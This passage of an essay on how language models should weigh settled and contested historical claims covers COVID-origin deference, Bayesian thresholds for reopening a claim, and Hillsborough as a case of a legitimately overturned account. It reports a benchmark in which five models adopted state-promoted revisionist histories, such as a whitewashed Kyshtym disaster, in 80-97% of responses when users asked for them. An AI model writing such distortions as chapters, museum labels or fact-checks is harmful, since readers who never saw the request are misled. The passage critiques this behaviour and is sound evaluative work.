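Even in March 2020, a better answer would have been that the genome showed no sign of engineering, that most virologists expected an animal source, and that nobody had yet found the animal or checked the laboratories' records. Very little of that would have needed changing five years later. In April 2025 the White House replaced a government website about COVID-19 with a page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin. A model that deferred to the White House then would have treated the question as settled too early, just as a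 model that deferred to leading journals would have in 2020, but with the opposite answer.

### Reopening what is settled

The opposite error is to treat an established fact as open because somebody wants it to be. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this error called HistoricalMisinfo, which covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, mostly in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event, the test includes one account based on mainstream scholarship and one based on a distortion that a government or movement had promoted.

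One entry is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and the Soviet authorities hid it. In the revisionist account, it was a small industrial accident and foreigners lied about the radiation. The researchers turned each event into 11 kinds of request, such as a plain question, a book chapter, a museum label or a commemorative speech. They gave the requests to five models, first neutrally and then with an instruction to use the revisionist version. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each response was closer to the scholarly account than to the revisionist one.

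| Model | Not closer to the scholarly account, neutral request | Same, when the user asked for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The models mostly followed the historical record when nobody pushed them, but abandoned it almost completely when pushed. They clearly had the scholarly account available, since they had just used it.

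Some of the failures under neutral requests may not be revisionism. One model, asked for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident in 1957, invented a dam burst. The judges also disagreed, with one failing 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another failing 28%. No professional historians helped to compile the events, and seven countries account for 84% of them. The models were small or medium-sized, and all are now old.

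The figures for revisionist requests need the most careful interpretation, because doing what a user asks isn't always wrong. A teacher might want a sample of Soviet propaganda about Kyshtym for a class to critique, and a novelist might need a speech for a dishonest minister. Ortu and colleagues include debate arguments among their requests, and writing one side of a debate on request doesn't necessarily present that side as right. The worrying cases are the book chapter, the museum label and the fact-check, because their readers will take the text as true and won't have seen the request. For these, a model could label the text as propaganda in a heading, or offer a chapter about how the authorities hid the disaster. A single rate across all 11 kinds of request can't show how often models responded in ways like these.

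Newer chatbots with search resist false stories better, judging by their answers to NPR's leading questions. But those questions only assume the falsehood, while HistoricalMisinfo's second set of requests instructs the model to write it. No published test seems to have tried such instructions on models released since the summer of 2026.

### What should reopen a settled claim

A user's insistence shouldn't reopen a settled question. People who deny a massacre would insist just as strongly whether or not it happened, so by Bayes' formula their insistence doesn't change the probability that it did, however many messages they send. An official denial shouldn't reopen the question either, if the government would have issued it in any case.

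Evidence can reopen a settled claim, but it has to be very strong. Suppose a claim has a 99.9% probability of being true, or odds of 999 to 1. If a careful inquiry finds against it, and that finding is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, the probability falls only to 99.1%. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely if the claim is false would lower it to about 50%. Hardly any single document is that strong, because somebody could have forged it or misread it. So a model should treat a settled claim as unlikely to be overturned without several independent pieces of evidence that also explain why the earlier evidence misled people.

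The Hillsborough disaster in Sheffield shows how an account that the authorities treat as closed can later be overturned. In April 1989 a crush at a football stadium killed 97 people, the last of whom died in 2021. The coroner at the first inquests ruled that everyone who died had suffered their fatal injuries by 3.15 that afternoon, so he heard no evidence about the emergency response after that time. The inquests ended in verdicts of accidental death. The families never accepted this, so the matter was not fully settled, but the authorities treated it as closed for two decades. In 2012 an independent panel published its findings from hundreds of thousands of pages of records. Medical evidence showed that as many as 41 of the victims might have survived with better care, and the files showed that police had altered many officers' statements. The High Court quashed the verdicts that December,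 and in 2016 a new jury found that the victims had been unlawfully killed.

The panel had new records that other people could read. These records concerned the exact claim in dispute, and the altered statements helped explain why the old account had lasted. People who call the Politburo's order on Katyn a forgery have no comparable evidence. Even if they could discredit that document, they would still have to explain the dates on the letters and diaries in the graves.

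Reopening one claim about an event doesn't make the others less certain. The Hillsborough Independent Panel's 2012 report gave nobody reason to doubt the date of the crush or the names of the dead. A model given new evidence should identify the claims that evidence affects and keep stating the rest plainly.

Suppose a user pastes in a document, apparently from a naval archive, that records a shell fired at Port Alder on the day of the explosion. The model shouldn't dismiss it just because the commission has already reported, or announce that the commission was wrong. It can explain what the document would imply if genuine, search for the archive's catalogue and for anyone who has examined the original, and compare the time of firing with the time of the blast. Until somebody has done those checks, the model's answer to other people who ask about Port Alder should stay the same.
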